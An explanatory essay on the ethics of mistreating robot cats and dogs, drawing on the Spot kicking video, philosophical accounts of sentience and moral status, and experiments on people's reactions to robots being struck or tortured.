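# Is it wrong to mistreat a robot cat or dog?

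## What are robot animals, and what counts as mistreating one?

A robot animal is a machine designed to look or behave like an animal. The term covers both a toy cat that purrs when a child strokes it and a four-legged machine, heavier than most dogs, that climbs stairs and crosses rough ground. Robot pets are the ones people keep for company. Few people believe that current machines feel anything, but many object when somebody hits one. Philosophers and roboticists disagree about whether that objection has any basis.

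The best-known case dates from February 2015, when Boston Dynamics, an American robotics company then owned by Google, published a YouTube video of Spot, a battery-powered robot dog weighing 160 pounds (about 73 kg). In two scenes, a man kicks Spot hard in the flank to show how well it keeps its balance. The robot lurches sideways and recovers its footing. In *Virtue and vice in our relationships with robots* (2020), the philosopher Robert Sparrow wrote that the video had about 20 million views and that many commenters felt sorry for the robot or called the kick "cruel". CNNMoney's *Google wants you to kick this robot puppy* (2015) quoted a Reddit user who knew that Spot was not sentient but expected "a twinge of guilt" after kicking it. PETA, the animal rights group, said that it would not lose sleep over the kicking, but added that most reasonable people find even the idea of such violence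 inappropriate.

Noel Sharkey, an emeritus professor of robotics at the University of Sheffield, told CNN that the kick could be unethical only if the robot could feel pain (reprinted in Hot Air's *Is it cruel to kick a robot dog?*, 2015). On his view, if the robot felt nothing, the man did nothing wrong. The Reddit user accepted that the robot felt nothing but was still uneasy about that conclusion.

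### Toys, companions and working machines

The cheapest robot animals are toys. Furby, a furry creature with its own vocabulary, went on sale in 1998 for $35. According to the website Robots Guide, it ran on a variant of the eight-bit chip used in the Apple II home computer, and by some estimates people have bought more than 40 million Furbies since. The toy maker Hasbro (2023) relaunched it with over 600 responses, and Bleeding Cool's *Hasbro Gets Funky with New Furby Release with Furby Vibes* reported another version for the summer of 2026.

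Companion robots are more expensive and more capable. Sony released its robot dog AIBO in 1999 and sold more than 150,000 before stopping production in 2006. It released a new model in 2018. In June 2026, Sony announced that it would stop selling the dog in Japan once stock ran out but would continue selling it in the United States for more than $3,000 (CP24, *Sony discontinues Japan sales of robot puppy 'aibo'*, 2026). In *The March of the Robot Dogs* (2002), Sparrow counted more than a dozen rivals to AIBO on the market, including the robot cat NeCoRo. NeCoRo could hardly move about, but it purred and stretched when its owner petted it, and its designers hoped this would lead to an emotional bond.

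Two robots widely used in the care of older people are based on much the same idea. Paro is a baby seal with sensors in its whiskers and body. The Joy for All cat has soft fur, responds to touch and motion, and is supposed to calm people with dementia and give them something to look after. Its maker, Ageless Innovation (2026), says that its robot pets had passed 750,000 "adoptions" by the end of 2025, in private homes, hospitals and memory-care units. This figure suggests that robot cats are no longer a curiosity, though it comes from a company press release and doesn't prove that the pets do any good. Pleo, a rubber-skinned baby dinosaur, doesn't resemble any animal that people could keep, but it has become a standard example in this debate because of how it behaves when someone picks it up by the tail.

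The newest robot pets use cameras and AI software to adjust to the people around them. Davis (2026), in *SwitchBot Kata Friends AI Pet Review*, lived for two weeks with a plump, bear-like robot that costs $700, rolls around the home on three wheels, and reacts to faces and hand gestures through a camera in its nose. In May 2026, Colin Angle, who used to run the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, unveiled a larger robot called the Familiar, which is still a prototype. WTOP News' *Roomba pioneer aims to crack the household market again* (2026) described it as the size of a bulldog, with touch-sensitive fake fur, and reported that it makes animal-like sounds and follows its owner to the kitchen. It does not talk, but it learns from what people say to it, and Banino (2026), in *The AI experts behind this adorable robot*, reported that its personality is meant to develop as its relationship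 with its owner deepens.

Four-legged robots built for work form a separate group. Boston Dynamics makes Spot, and the Chinese company Unitree sells lighter, cheaper machines with the same body plan. Engineers gave them four legs because legs can handle stairs and rubble. In 2015, Spot had a cluster of spinning sensors where a dog's face would be, and nobody had programmed it to seem sad.

### What "it looks hurt" consists of

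In *Do we love robots more than animals?*, Kate Darling, who studies human-robot interaction at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, describes asking a friend to hold her new Pleo, a robot dinosaur, up by the tail. She knew what was inside the toy. Its tilt sensor registered the change of angle, its motors whirred, and it twisted and squirmed with its eyes bulging. After a second or two it whimpered. Its cries grew more urgent until Darling became uncomfortable and asked her friend to put it down. She then petted the robot to make it feel better.

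A program connects the sensor to the whimper. It could be written in several ways, but a simple version would work like this. The sensor sends a number to the processor many times a second, and the program checks whether that number is within the normal range for standing or walking. If the number stays outside the range, the program changes a stored value, which the programmers may have named "distress" for their own convenience. The program then looks up that value in a table that lists which motors to turn, how far to turn them, and which sound to play. If the value stays at "distress" for a few seconds, the program switches to a louder sound. When the robot is level again, the value changes back and the crying stops.

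The AIBO of 2002 had a richer set of such states. Sparrow's description, which he took from Sony's publicity, lists drives called Movement, Fear, Recharge and Search, together with six "emotions" (happiness, anger, fear, sadness, surprise and dislike). AIBO expressed them by wagging its tail, by changing the colour and shape of its eyes, and by barking, whining or growling. Sony's promotional material called the emotions real, but the description supports only the claim that "fear" was the name of a condition in the program that made some behaviours more likely than others. The programmers also chose which sound went with which condition. Pleo's programmers could have made it giggle when it hung upside down by changing only the recording and a few motor commands.

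Spot is different because it had no whimper to play. When a boot pushes the robot sideways, sensors detect that the body is tipping, and the software works out where the feet must go to stop the fall. The legs scramble and the body dips as the robot makes this correction. Boston Dynamics gave a similar account of a smaller model, SpotMini, which a man obstructed with a hockey stick and then dragged back by a strap while it tried to get through a door. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *People freaked out after robot dogs opened a door* (2018) cited the company's summary, which said the software adjusts the legs and body when something pushes the robot off balance.

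Viewers saw signs of distress in Spot when it was kicked. In The Register's *NERDS KICK PUPPY 'bot in brutal attack* (2015), the reporter thought that Spot looked "hurt" that anybody would want to kick it. The Independent's *Robot dog* described a brief moment when the robot "seems to cower" and attributed it to projection combined with the mechanisms that keep the robot upright. This seems right, since a real dog also staggers and drops its body after a kick, and people who have seen this imagine that the robot is hurt too. So a robot can look hurt because a designer wanted it to, as with Pleo, or because the way it keeps its balance happens to resemble the movements of an animal in distress. In both cases we can explain the whole display without mentioning pain, so the display alone is poor evidence of pain. This doesn't quite prove that the robot feels none, since a biologist can also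 explain much of a dog's yelp in terms of nerves and muscles.

### Five kinds of act

Mistreatment here means doing to a robot animal what would be cruel or neglectful if done to a real one. Such an act may or may not be wrong. The kick in the Spot video counts as mistreatment because it would be cruel to kick a real dog to test its balance, but the kick may still have been perfectly acceptable.

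Kicking Spot was a test. The news site RICentral calls kicking a standard method of testing robots during development, although some people have called it "robot abuse". An engineer who wants a robot to survive a collision has to hit it at some point. The tester wants information, and the robot's appearance of distress adds nothing to it. Boston Dynamics also tested its two-legged robot Atlas this way. Staff struck and pushed it with a hockey stick in videos that *I saw it on YouTube* (Kuster et al.) discusses alongside those of Spot.

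Rough play has no such purpose. A child throws a Furby down the stairs to hear what it will say at the bottom, or two friends wrestle an AIBO for its ball. Play can overlap with testing. In another clip from 2015, Google co-founder Larry Page lightly kicks Spot to see whether it can right itself, and a circle of onlookers laughs.

Tormenting a robot means mistreating it to enjoy its display of distress. Somebody who holds Pleo by the tail because he enjoys the crying is tormenting it, and he would lose interest if the speaker broke. Someone testing the robot may handle it in exactly the same way, which is one reason the Spot video divided its audience. CNNMoney described the employees as "gleefully smiling" while they kicked Spot, and a viewer who notices the smiles may well think they were doing something other than engineering.

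Neglect means leaving something undone, and the idea fits robots badly. A dog that nobody feeds will starve, whereas an AIBO with a flat battery just stops until somebody charges it. Still, owners can feel that they are neglecting a robot. The Christian Science Monitor's *If you kick a robotic dog, is it wrong?* quotes an AIBO owner named Boutchia, who considered selling her robot Lila but decided against it. She felt guilty when she played with her two newer robot dogs, although she knew that Lila could not care. Sony's publicity encouraged this way of thinking by telling buyers that AIBO would grow from infant to adult according to how much they played with it, so an ignored dog would stay immature.

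Darling and a friend once tried to get workshop participants to destroy several Pleos, and met with great reluctance. Here too the comparison with animals is imperfect, because a robot's memories can outlast its body. Sony stores the memories of its current robot dogs online for owners who subscribe, so what someone loses when he smashes a robot may depend on whether a copy survives. How a robot is destroyed also matters. Taking apart a broken toy for recycling is hardly mistreatment. Sparrow imagines a far more lifelike robot dog that can flinch, cower and cry out, and a man who beats it in a mounting rage until he "kills" it with a baseball bat. Sparrow finds it hard not to think that the man is doing something reprehensible, even if he owns the robot and bought it for this purpose.

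### Sentience, moral status and indirect duties

Sentience is the capacity to have experiences that feel good or bad. Pain is the usual example, but in *Could a robot feel pain?*, the computer scientist Amanda Sharkey (2025) points out that it is only one sign of sentience, since sentient beings can also feel pleasure and other emotions, and they have a subjective view of the world. She distinguishes pain from nociception, a reflex response to a harmful stimulus that can occur without any feeling.

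A being has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake, and such a being can be wronged. A man who kicks a dog for fun wrongs the dog, even if it has no owner and no one ever finds out, whereas kicking a stone wrongs nobody. Most people today would say the difference is that the dog can suffer, and Noel Sharkey assumes this in his verdict on the Spot video. But sentience and moral status are separate ideas, and not every philosopher has linked them. In Sparrow's summary, Immanuel Kant reserved moral status for rational beings. Animals could suffer, but they did not "count" and could not be wronged because they were not rational.

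Kant still condemned cruelty to animals. He thought that people who are insensitive to animals' suffering are more likely to treat other people badly, and that cruelty to animals is wrong for that reason and to that extent. This makes the duty not to be cruel to animals an indirect duty, which is a duty that concerns one thing but is owed to someone else. Property also gives rise to indirect duties. If I smash my neighbour's AIBO, for example, I wrong my neighbour.

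Many readers now find Kant's account of dogs unsatisfying because it includes no duties to the dog itself. But a robot dog may be what Kant took a real dog to be, a thing that nobody can wrong but that people can still have duties about. That raises the question of whom those duties are owed to. Property rights cannot be the whole answer, since the man with the baseball bat owns his robot. The duty may be owed to the people and real animals he may treat worse afterwards. Or the fault may lie in the man himself, and there may be no victim.

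### What people know about the robot

The meaning of a kick can also depend on what the person kicking believes. In the simplest case, as in the Spot video, everyone involved knows that the robot is a machine and feels nothing. Most owners of early robot pets probably knew this too. Sparrow thought AIBO's plastic surfaces and mechanical gait left little room for the illusion of life, and he suspected that most buyers wanted a cool toy.

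Other people are confused, either about feelings or about identity. Someone confused about feelings may know that AIBO is a robot and yet believe that it is sad when left alone. Someone confused about identity may take a robot for a real animal, as a person with advanced dementia might do with a purring Joy for All cat, or may take a living animal for a machine. A person who hits a robot cat believing it is alive intends to hurt an animal. Better information or a closer look would ordinarily correct either kind of confusion.

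If a robot looked and behaved so much like a cat that nobody could tell the difference, however carefully they looked, a person would not be careless or deluded in treating it as one. No robot pet on sale is close to being that realistic. In *I Bought a Robot Cat for My Rabbit*, Ericka Johnson introduced a Joy for All tabby to a series of household pets. She found that people could always see which animal it was supposed to be, while the rabbits, cats and dogs mostly ignored it. She had to hide food behind its ears to get them to approach. Not every designer is trying to make robots that realistic, either. Angle says he gave the Familiar a shape that is neither dog nor cat to avoid the preconceptions people have about both.

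## Can today's robot cats and dogs be hurt?

Noel Sharkey's verdict on the Spot video rests on two claims, that cruelty can wrong only a being that can suffer and that today's robot animals cannot suffer. If both are true, a person who kicks a robot animal does not wrong it. Anyone who rejects this conclusion has to show either that a thing can have moral status without being able to suffer, or that robot animals feel more than most people think.

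### What gives a cat moral status

In *Robots with Moral Status?*, the philosopher David DeGrazia (2022) begins with a person who torments a cat for enjoyment. This is wrong, and DeGrazia thinks it is reason enough that it seriously harms the cat for no good purpose. Anyone who accepts that reason accepts that the cat matters for her own sake. From this he develops a definition in which a being has moral status if and only if it has interests, people have obligations about how they treat it, and those obligations are based on its interests. The cat meets this definition because she has an interest in avoiding pain, and that interest explains why people have an obligation not to abuse her.

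A thing can have needs without having interests. A car needs oil, and a painting needs protection from vandals if it is to stay beautiful, but neither experiences what happens to it. DeGrazia concludes that sentient beings have interests and nothing else does. On this account, an AIBO needs a charged battery only in the sense that a car needs oil.

DeGrazia understands sentience broadly, to include satisfaction, frustration and caring about how things turn out. I think this is right, because people with congenital analgesia, a rare genetic disorder, cannot feel pain, but Amanda Sharkey points out that they are clearly sentient, and it is possible to be cruel to them. So "suffer" in the argument has to cover fear and misery as well as pain. DeGrazia imagines a robot that has no bodily sensations but is annoyed at getting a child to school late. If the annoyance were real, the robot would have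 moral status.

*Introduction to Artificial Consciousness* (2025) reports that most philosophers who write about conscious machines regard the capacity for experiences such as pain as sufficient for moral status. But the argument about robots also needs the more controversial claim that this capacity is necessary.

Some philosophers think more than sentience matters. Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015) point out that rational capacities would matter most on a broadly Kantian view, and the capacity for pain and pleasure on a utilitarian one. *Artificial Persons* (2026) argues that personhood captures what is likely to matter about AI systems better than sentience does, because persons deserve more than sentience alone would entitle them to.

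Others require less than sentience. Paul Taylor, Gary Varner and Mary Anne Warren have all defended life itself as a basis for moral status. DeGrazia replies that a plant or a bacterium cannot care whether it survives. Frances Kamm gave him a harder case, about angel-like beings that find nothing pleasant or unpleasant but still have a sort of preference for acting on their values. Stopping them from doing so seems to set back their interests. DeGrazia answers that either the angels mind failing, in which case they are sentient, or they are so indifferent that nothing can harm them. He holds this view tentatively, and he offers unpersuaded readers a weaker condition, that a being must be conscious and have either feelings or values. David Gunkel and Mark Coeckelbergh are the furthest from his view. As Sharkey describes their relational view, a robot that has a name and lives in someone's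 home as a companion should have moral status, whatever its inner properties.

A robot cat is not alive, rational or a person, so on every view but the relational one, people could wrong it only if it were conscious. Even Kamm's angels are conscious. The relational view could give a robot cat moral status even if it feels nothing. DeGrazia rejects that view, though he says he lacks the space to rebut it properly.

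### Damage signals and pain

The International Association for the Study of Pain defines pain as "an unpleasant sensory and emotional experience" of the kind that goes with actual or potential tissue damage. Nociception, the reflex response to harm, need not involve any experience. Sharkey gives examples of injury without pain and pain without injury. Soldiers wounded in battle may feel nothing at first, because acute stress can suppress pain, and amputees can feel pain in a limb that is no longer there. *A Review of Pain Assessment in Pigs* notes that even amoebae, which have no brain, can avoid a harmful stimulus.

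Engineers have built nociception into several robots. Sharkey describes a 2017 system in which a collision makes an "artificial robot nervous system" produce pulses. The pulse rate determines how a robot arm protects itself, and the strongest response is to move back from the object. *Design and Human Evaluation of Tactile Withdrawal Reflexes* (2026) describes an arm with artificial skin, in which software converts a change in pressure into a number called the "pain gain". The paper calls this artificial nociception and distinguishes it from subjective pain.

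Press coverage sometimes overstates what robots can feel. City University of Hong Kong's *Prof. YU Xinge’s Research Team Develops Neuromorphic Robotic e-skin* (2025) announced an electronic skin with "active pain detection" for humanoid robots. The website BGR reported it under the headline "Can Robots Feel Pain? This New Artificial Skin Makes It Possible". The skin responds to intense or persistent pressure with a protective reflex, without central processing. It reproduces the part of the human response that does not depend on feeling, as when a hand jerks away from a hot stove before the person feels pain.

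Researchers also sometimes use words for feelings loosely. *Your Robot Will Feel You Now* (2026), a paper on empathy in robots, cites a Roomba returning to its charger as an example of a robot handling a "distressed" state, a use of the word that would also apply to a thermostat in a cold room.

### Three criteria from animal research

People have denied that real dogs feel pain, too. Nicolas Malebranche, a follower of Descartes, wrote in the seventeenth century that dogs and cats "cry without pain". He was wrong about dogs, so anyone who makes the same claim about robots should be able to explain why robots are different. Part of the explanation is that biologists have found ways to test whether an animal feels pain. Sharkey complains that philosophers who speculate about robot pain pay little attention to this research.

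One of her examples comes from Victoria Braithwaite and Lynne Sneddon, who experimented on trout. They injected some fish with bee venom or vinegar, injected others with harmless saline, and only handled the rest. The fish that received venom or vinegar behaved as though in distress and responded abnormally to changes in their tank. Morphine restored their normal behaviour. Some scientists still attribute these results to reflexes, but the experiment tested how the fish responded to their surroundings and to a painkiller, as well as whether they looked hurt.

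Sharkey takes three main criteria for pain from research like this: a central nervous system, behaviour that changes in response to pain, and the effect of painkillers. *A History of Pain Studies and Changing Attitudes* reports considerable disagreement about which criteria are useful. Sharkey's three can still help us compare a live cat, a simple toy cat that purrs when a child strokes it, and a robot dog with damage sensors. Suppose engineers combined three things that already exist: a machine like Spot, the Hong Kong skin, and the best pain-learning software in Sharkey's review.

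The cat clearly has the right kind of nervous system. Humans and other vertebrates share nociceptors, the pathways that lead from them, and the areas of the central nervous system that process their signals. Sneddon and her colleagues look for the involvement of brain areas that regulate motivated behaviour, including learning and fear, so having a processor somewhere in the body is not enough to meet this criterion. The robot dog has no known equivalent of these areas, and its skin triggers the reflex without involving the main processor.

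To be evidence of pain, a change in behaviour has to go beyond a reflex. An animal in pain may limp, guard a wound, avoid the place where it was injured, or balance harm against other goals. A pure reflex should be the same whether an animal is hungry or full, so biologists look for responses that vary with the animal's state. *Trade-Offs between Avoidance of Noxious Electric Shock and Avoidance of Bright Light* reports responses of this kind in shore crabs, but warns that no single criterion can establish pain.

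A robot dog could presumably learn to avoid a boot that had kicked it if it had the software that Feng and Zeng tested in 2022 on Nao, a humanoid robot. In the experiment, which Sharkey describes, a black object hit Nao's arm, and the software learned to link the object to the firing of a "pain" module. When the camera detected the object again, the robot could avoid it. The simple toy cat reacts to handling but doesn't learn from it.

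There is direct evidence that painkillers reduce facial signs of pain in cats. In *Facial expressions of pain in cats*, Evangelista, Watanabe and colleagues (2019) filmed 35 client-owned cats and 20 control cats and scored their ears, eyes, muzzle, whiskers and head position. They gave the cats in pain a painkiller and filmed them again an hour later. The scores fell from 0.72 to 0.44, out of a maximum of 1, according to the review *How facial expressions reveal acute pain in domestic animals*. A robot has no body chemistry for a painkiller to act on.

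| Criterion | Live cat | Robot dog with damage sensors | Toy cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central nervous system | Yes, with the same basic pain structures as humans | No, only sensors and a processor | No, only sensors and a chip |
| Behaviour changed by pain | Yes, including changes in face and posture | Partly: it withdraws and can learn to avoid an object | No, only fixed reactions to handling |
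| Effect of painkillers | Yes, grimace scores fall | None | None |

The robot dog's partial success is weak evidence that it feels pain. A programmer could also make it balance harm against other goals, such as by making it tolerate more pressure on its skin when its battery is low and the charger is near. The program would only have to compare a few numbers. Such behaviour is evidence of pain in crabs partly because nobody programmed crabs to do it.

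But the robot's failures are also weaker evidence than they seem. Morphine acts on a cat's body chemistry, which a machine would lack even if it could feel pain. DeGrazia observes that robots have no neuroanatomy to compare with ours and did not evolve, so two of the usual kinds of evidence for animal consciousness are unavailable. The table shows that the main reasons for believing that cats feel pain do not apply to robots, but it does not show that robots feel nothing.

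### Why the robot dog screams

John Danaher, in *Welcoming Robots into the Moral Circle*, holds that a robot can have moral status if it behaves roughly like an animal that has it. Jilles Smids (2020), in *Danaher’s Ethical Behaviourism*, replies that behaviour is only part of the evidence. He imagines a sophisticated robot dog that wags its tail when it sees its owner and, when kicked, screams realistically and runs away. It might scream because it feels pain or because its designers made it simulate a dog in pain.

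Smids thinks the explanation from design is far more plausible. Designers can make a robot dog scream without making it feel pain, and nobody knows how to build one that feels pain. Even if designers knew how, adding pain would complicate the design without improving what the robot does. A real dog has no designer who wanted it to look hurt. It also shares ancestors with us, and its brain is similar enough to ours that we can infer it feels something when it screams.

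This also answers the objection that a biologist can explain much of a dog's yelp by nerves and muscles. The same kinds of nerves and brain processes lead to pain in humans, so the biological explanation supports the belief that the dog is in pain. We know of no creature in which a tilt sensor and a table of sounds lead to pain.

Smids's explanation fits Pleo better than Spot, whose balancing software is enough to explain its movements. Robots that learn are a little harder to judge, because their programmers may not have chosen each movement. Even so, if a robot whimpers because whimpering has made its owner pick it up, the whimpering isn't much reason to believe the robot is unhappy. Smids accepts that a robot dog could in principle feel real pain, but concludes that the one he describes is very likely not sentient.

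Sharkey goes further and doubts that any robot could become sentient. She argues that a living body's cells work together to maintain its organisation, whereas a robot depends on parts that come from elsewhere, and engineers can add or remove a sensor without disturbing any such unity. She also argues that without a nervous system there is no conscious self to experience pain. She may be right, but this assumes that feeling requires a living body, which her opponents deny.

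### Could the right program be enough?

The philosophers John Basl and Eric Schwitzgebel set out the opposing position in *Here's why AI deserves the same rights as animals* (The Next Web, 2019). On what they call "liberal" views, consciousness requires only well-organised information processing. A system might need a flexible model of itself in relation to the objects around it, the ability to direct its attention, and long-term planning. On "conservative" views, consciousness might require specific biological features, such as a brain very much like a mammal's. They do not claim to know which views are correct.

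DeGrazia describes a test, developed by Susan Schneider and Edwin Turner, that gives one reason to take the liberal view seriously. Surgeons would gradually replace parts of a patient's brain with microchips that did the same work, and after each step they would ask the patient whether any conscious experience was missing. If the patient noticed no loss, the result would suggest that chips can support consciousness, at least inside a human head. Henry Shevlin makes a related moral proposal. As Danaher summarises it in *What Matters for Moral Status*, we should recognise robots as moral patients, or beings with moral status, if they are cognitively equivalent to humans or animals that we already recognise as moral patients.

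If the liberal view is correct, a mistake could be serious. In Northeastern University's *Does artificial intelligence deserve the same ethical protections we give to animals?*, Basl describes a "nightmare scenario" in which people create a machine mind and unknowingly cause it pain. A robot with a mind like a mouse's could not tell anyone it was suffering.

Even on the liberal view, there is little reason to think that current robot pets can feel. A toy cat that purrs when touched has no flexible model of itself and plans nothing. The AIBO of 2002 had more internal states, but labelling one of them "fear" did not give it a flexible self-model or the ability to plan. Spot comes closer, since it has to track its own body in relation to the ground, and the newest robot pets recognise faces and adapt to their owners. These abilities are only part of what Basl and Schwitzgebel list, and are still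 far from the mental life of a mouse. In 2019, they wrote that most mainstream theories did not count any existing AI as conscious in a way that would merit ethical consideration. AI has improved enormously since then, so their judgement does not settle the question for every machine today, but it still looks right for robot cats and dogs.

Being conscious would not be enough to make a robot capable of being hurt. DeGrazia distinguishes consciousness from sentience, and on his view a robot that was aware of its surroundings but found nothing pleasant or unpleasant would have no interests. The same applies to neglect. Sharkey asks whether a robot left in a dark cupboard with nothing to do is suffering, and answers that current robots have no drive towards stimulation or friendship beyond what programmers have given them. A liberal could reply that evolution gave cats their drives too, but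 that reply works only if the robot minds when its drive goes unsatisfied, and nothing about an AIBO suggests that it does.

Conservatives need not rule out consciousness in every robot either. Smids discusses Kevin Warwick, who grew a network of neurons from a rat foetus and connected it to a robot. Warwick speculates that a much larger such network could become conscious. Robot pets contain no such tissue, so they don't count as conscious on the conservative view either. There is still a small chance that they feel something, and what people should do about that chance is a separate question.

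### No wrong to the robot

So unless the relational view is correct, people who kick Spot, make Pleo cry or leave an AIBO in a cupboard almost certainly do not wrong the robot. Noel Sharkey went further and concluded that kicking Spot was not unethical at all. That does not follow, because people may have indirect duties concerning the robot even if they owe nothing to the robot itself.

DeGrazia's example of the cat has the same gap. He calls the harm to the cat a sufficient reason to condemn the person who torments her, but there may be other reasons that would still apply if the cat were a machine. Amanda Sharkey seems to think there are. She finds no reason to believe that current or near-future robots will feel pain, and she thinks protecting them from it would waste scarce resources. But she also writes that letting people harm robots is probably a bad idea, because it could make those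 people cruel and uncaring.

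## How do people react when a robot animal is mistreated?

Many people who watched a man kick Spot felt sorry for the robot, and some called the kick cruel. Online comments are a poor guide to how people in general react, because they come only from those who choose to write them. Psychologists and roboticists have studied these reactions more carefully in experiments using toy dinosaurs, mechanical bugs, humanlike robots and written stories.

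Someone who sees Pleo cry while a person holds it by the tail may feel distressed, believe that Pleo is suffering, or judge that the person is doing something wrong. These reactions often occur together, but they don't have to. A viewer can be distressed by the crying while knowing that it comes from a speaker, or condemn the person without feeling distressed. Most of the experiments measured only one or two of these reactions, and readers can easily mistake a result about distress for one about belief or moral judgement.

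### Distress at a crying dinosaur

Rosenthal-von der Pütten, Krämer and colleagues (2012), in *An Experimental Study on Emotional Reactions Towards a Robot*, showed people two videos of Pleo, a robot dinosaur. In one, a person treated it kindly, and in the other, a person tortured it. According to Scientific American's *Human Hearts Bleed for Abused Robots*, 40 volunteers saw Pleo purr and babble when shown affection, and cry and make choking noises when abused. Some of the volunteers had played with a Pleo for ten minutes beforehand, and others had never seen one.

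The volunteers were more physiologically aroused during the torture video than during the friendly one. Afterwards they reported more negative feelings, fewer positive ones, and concern for the robot. Having played with Pleo for ten minutes beforehand made no difference, which suggests that people did not need to know the robot to feel for it, though ten minutes is very little time to form an attachment.

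This is good evidence that the volunteers were distressed, but not that they believed Pleo was in pain, because people also feel for characters in films, and choking noises are unpleasant whatever makes them. In a follow-up, the researchers scanned the brains of 14 volunteers. IEEE Spectrum's *Brain Scans Show Humans Feel for Robots* describes clips featuring a woman in a green T-shirt, a green box and Pleo. Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018), who review such research in *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching the robot off?*, report that mistreatment of a human and of Pleo produced similar patterns of activity in limbic structures, which are parts of the brain involved in emotion. But Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond the Uncanny Valley* that the activity was significantly stronger for the human. With only 14 volunteers, the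 scans add a little support to the first experiment, and they too concern what people felt rather than what they believed about Pleo.

People also feel guilty when they mistreat a robot themselves. Marieke Wieringa, then a doctoral student at Radboud University in the Netherlands, asked some participants to shake a robot that sometimes made pitiful noises. She told heise online for *Study* that people felt guiltier about treating a robot badly if it simulated pain. Guilt is closer to moral judgement than distress is, but people can feel guilty about something they don't think was wrong, as the AIBO owner Boutchia did when she played with her newer robots instead of Lila.

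### Hesitating to strike

Darling, Nandy and Breazeal (2015), in *Empathic concern and the effect of stories in human-robot interaction*, measured people's behavior as well as their feelings. They asked 101 people to observe a Hexbug Nano, a small robotic toy that looks like an insect. The experimenter then fixed the toy in place with a magnet, brought out a hidden mallet, and told the participant to hit the toy. The researchers timed how long each person took to do it.

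Participants hesitated longer, on average, before hitting the robot if they had first read a story about it. In one story the robot was Frank, who was friendly but easily distracted, liked the colour red, and had been excited since playing with some other bugs the week before. In another the robot had no name, but it had been around the laboratory for months and had behaved oddly since getting out of the building. The average hesitation was 5.44 seconds for Frank, 6.06 seconds for the unnamed robot, and 3.53 seconds when participants had read nothing.

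Almost all of this difference came from robots that had not moved. A story raised the average delay for these robots from 2.58 to 6.45 seconds. For robots that had been moving, it raised the delay only from 4.44 to 5.05 seconds, which could easily be chance. Movement had no clear effect overall, though the researchers had expected it to make people hesitate longer. They suggest that some participants disliked insects, or found such a simple toy disappointing after a story about Frank's personality.

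A participant might also pause because the toy looks expensive, so the researchers used a standard questionnaire that measures, among other things, how readily people feel compassion for others. People with high compassion scores hesitated for 6.39 seconds on average, compared with 3.55 seconds for people with low scores. So empathy probably explains part of the delay. The researchers did not measure whether anyone thought that the Hexbug could suffer or that hitting it was wrong.

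Darling had already seen a much stronger reaction at a conference workshop in Geneva, which she describes in *Could You Kill a Robot Dinosaur?* (2021). About 30 adults spent around 45 minutes playing with five Pleo robot dinosaurs, naming them and dressing them up for a fashion show. She and her co-organiser then told the groups to punish their Pleos, and nobody would hit one hard. One woman took out her robot's batteries and sheepishly explained that she was trying to spare it the pain. When people balked at destroying the robots, the organisers threatened to destroy all five, and a man eventually took a hatchet to his group's Pleo.

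In the discussion afterwards, everyone agreed that Pleo was an unfeeling machine. They still felt uncomfortable about mistreating it, but most of them thought that giving robots legal protection from abuse would be ridiculous. Darling says the faces in her photographs gave her a different impression of what people believed, but people can be horrified by something they know is harmless. She acknowledges that the workshop wasn't science. It had no comparison group, and spending 45 minutes naming and dressing a robot may have made people more reluctant to harm it, as the story about Frank did with the Hexbug.

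### A doll, a Furby and a hamster

Freedom Baird, a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, bought a Furby in 1999 and found that she hurried to turn it upright whenever it said "Me scared". In a test based on her later suggestion, the American radio programme Radiolab (2011) gave six children, aged about seven or eight, a Barbie doll, a Furby and a live hamster. The children held each one upside down until they felt uncomfortable.

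The children held Barbie upside down for about five minutes, until their arms got tired. They held the Furby for about a minute, but turned the hamster upright after eight seconds on average. Some of the children thought the Furby felt fear as they did, some didn't, and some weren't sure. Darling notes that adults like her and Baird, who were sure it didn't, reacted in much the same way.

This was a radio demonstration with six children, so the exact times mean little. The children also picked up the Furby after the hamster, and holding a frightened animal first may have made them more sensitive to the toy's complaints. Still, the comparison is useful because it includes a real animal. The robot animal upset the children more than a doll did, but far less than the hamster.

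### The robot's shape and the viewer's outlook

Yang and colleagues wanted to know whether people react more strongly when a robot looks more human. They recruited 201 people online and showed each one of three videos, all about 35 seconds long. In the first, a person broke the legs off a six-legged robot spider one by one. In the second, people repeatedly knocked over a two-legged robot by kicking and pushing it. In the third, people hit, shoved and taunted a robot made by Unitree.

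The paper is unclear about what the Unitree robot looked like. The description of the methods calls it a humanoid, but the discussion of the participants' answers calls it animal-like and four-legged. *Whether We Care, How We Reason* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a second paper on the experiment, identifies it as the Unitree G1, which is a humanoid. If that is right, the experiment had no robot dog, and its only animal-shaped robot was the spider.

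People who watched the spider reported the least anger, with an average score of 3.04, compared with 4.19 for the two-legged robot and 4.12 for the Unitree. They also reported less guilt than people who watched the two-legged robot, but the smaller gap in guilt between the spider and the Unitree could be due to chance. Software that analysed webcam footage found more angry facial expressions in response to the two-legged robot than to either of the others. Viewers also rated the two-legged robot the eeriest, so eeriness did not stop people from getting angry on its behalf.

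The robots' shapes may not explain these differences, because the videos also showed different acts. According to the 2026 paper, the people in the two-legged and humanoid videos were laughing as they kicked and pushed the robots. The paper mentions no laughter in the spider video, and several viewers assumed it was a test of how well the robot could walk with fewer legs. Viewers may have been less angry because the robot looked like a spider, or because the person seemed to have a reason for breaking it.

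The written answers separate feeling, belief and judgement better than the scores do. One viewer of the spider wrote, "It is morally acceptable, I still felt hurt seeing it", and could not explain why. Others denied that robots have feelings but still condemned what they saw. Viewers of the two-legged robot called it a moral failing to bully something that can't fight back, and said that a person who treats a robot badly would probably like to treat people badly too. Some viewers of the spider objected only to the waste of destroying a working machine.

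In the 2026 paper, Yang and colleagues tested whether people's moral outlook affects their reactions. The paper reports the same number of participants, average age and numbers of men and women as the 2025 paper, so it almost certainly draws on the same people and does not count as independent confirmation. Participants answered a questionnaire on how much weight they put on care and fairness, and how much on loyalty, authority and purity. The researchers subtracted the second score from the first and split the participants at the median. The group that put relatively more weight on care and fairness was more willing to be physically near the robots. The researchers found no significant evidence that outlook changed how the robot's form affected people's reactions.

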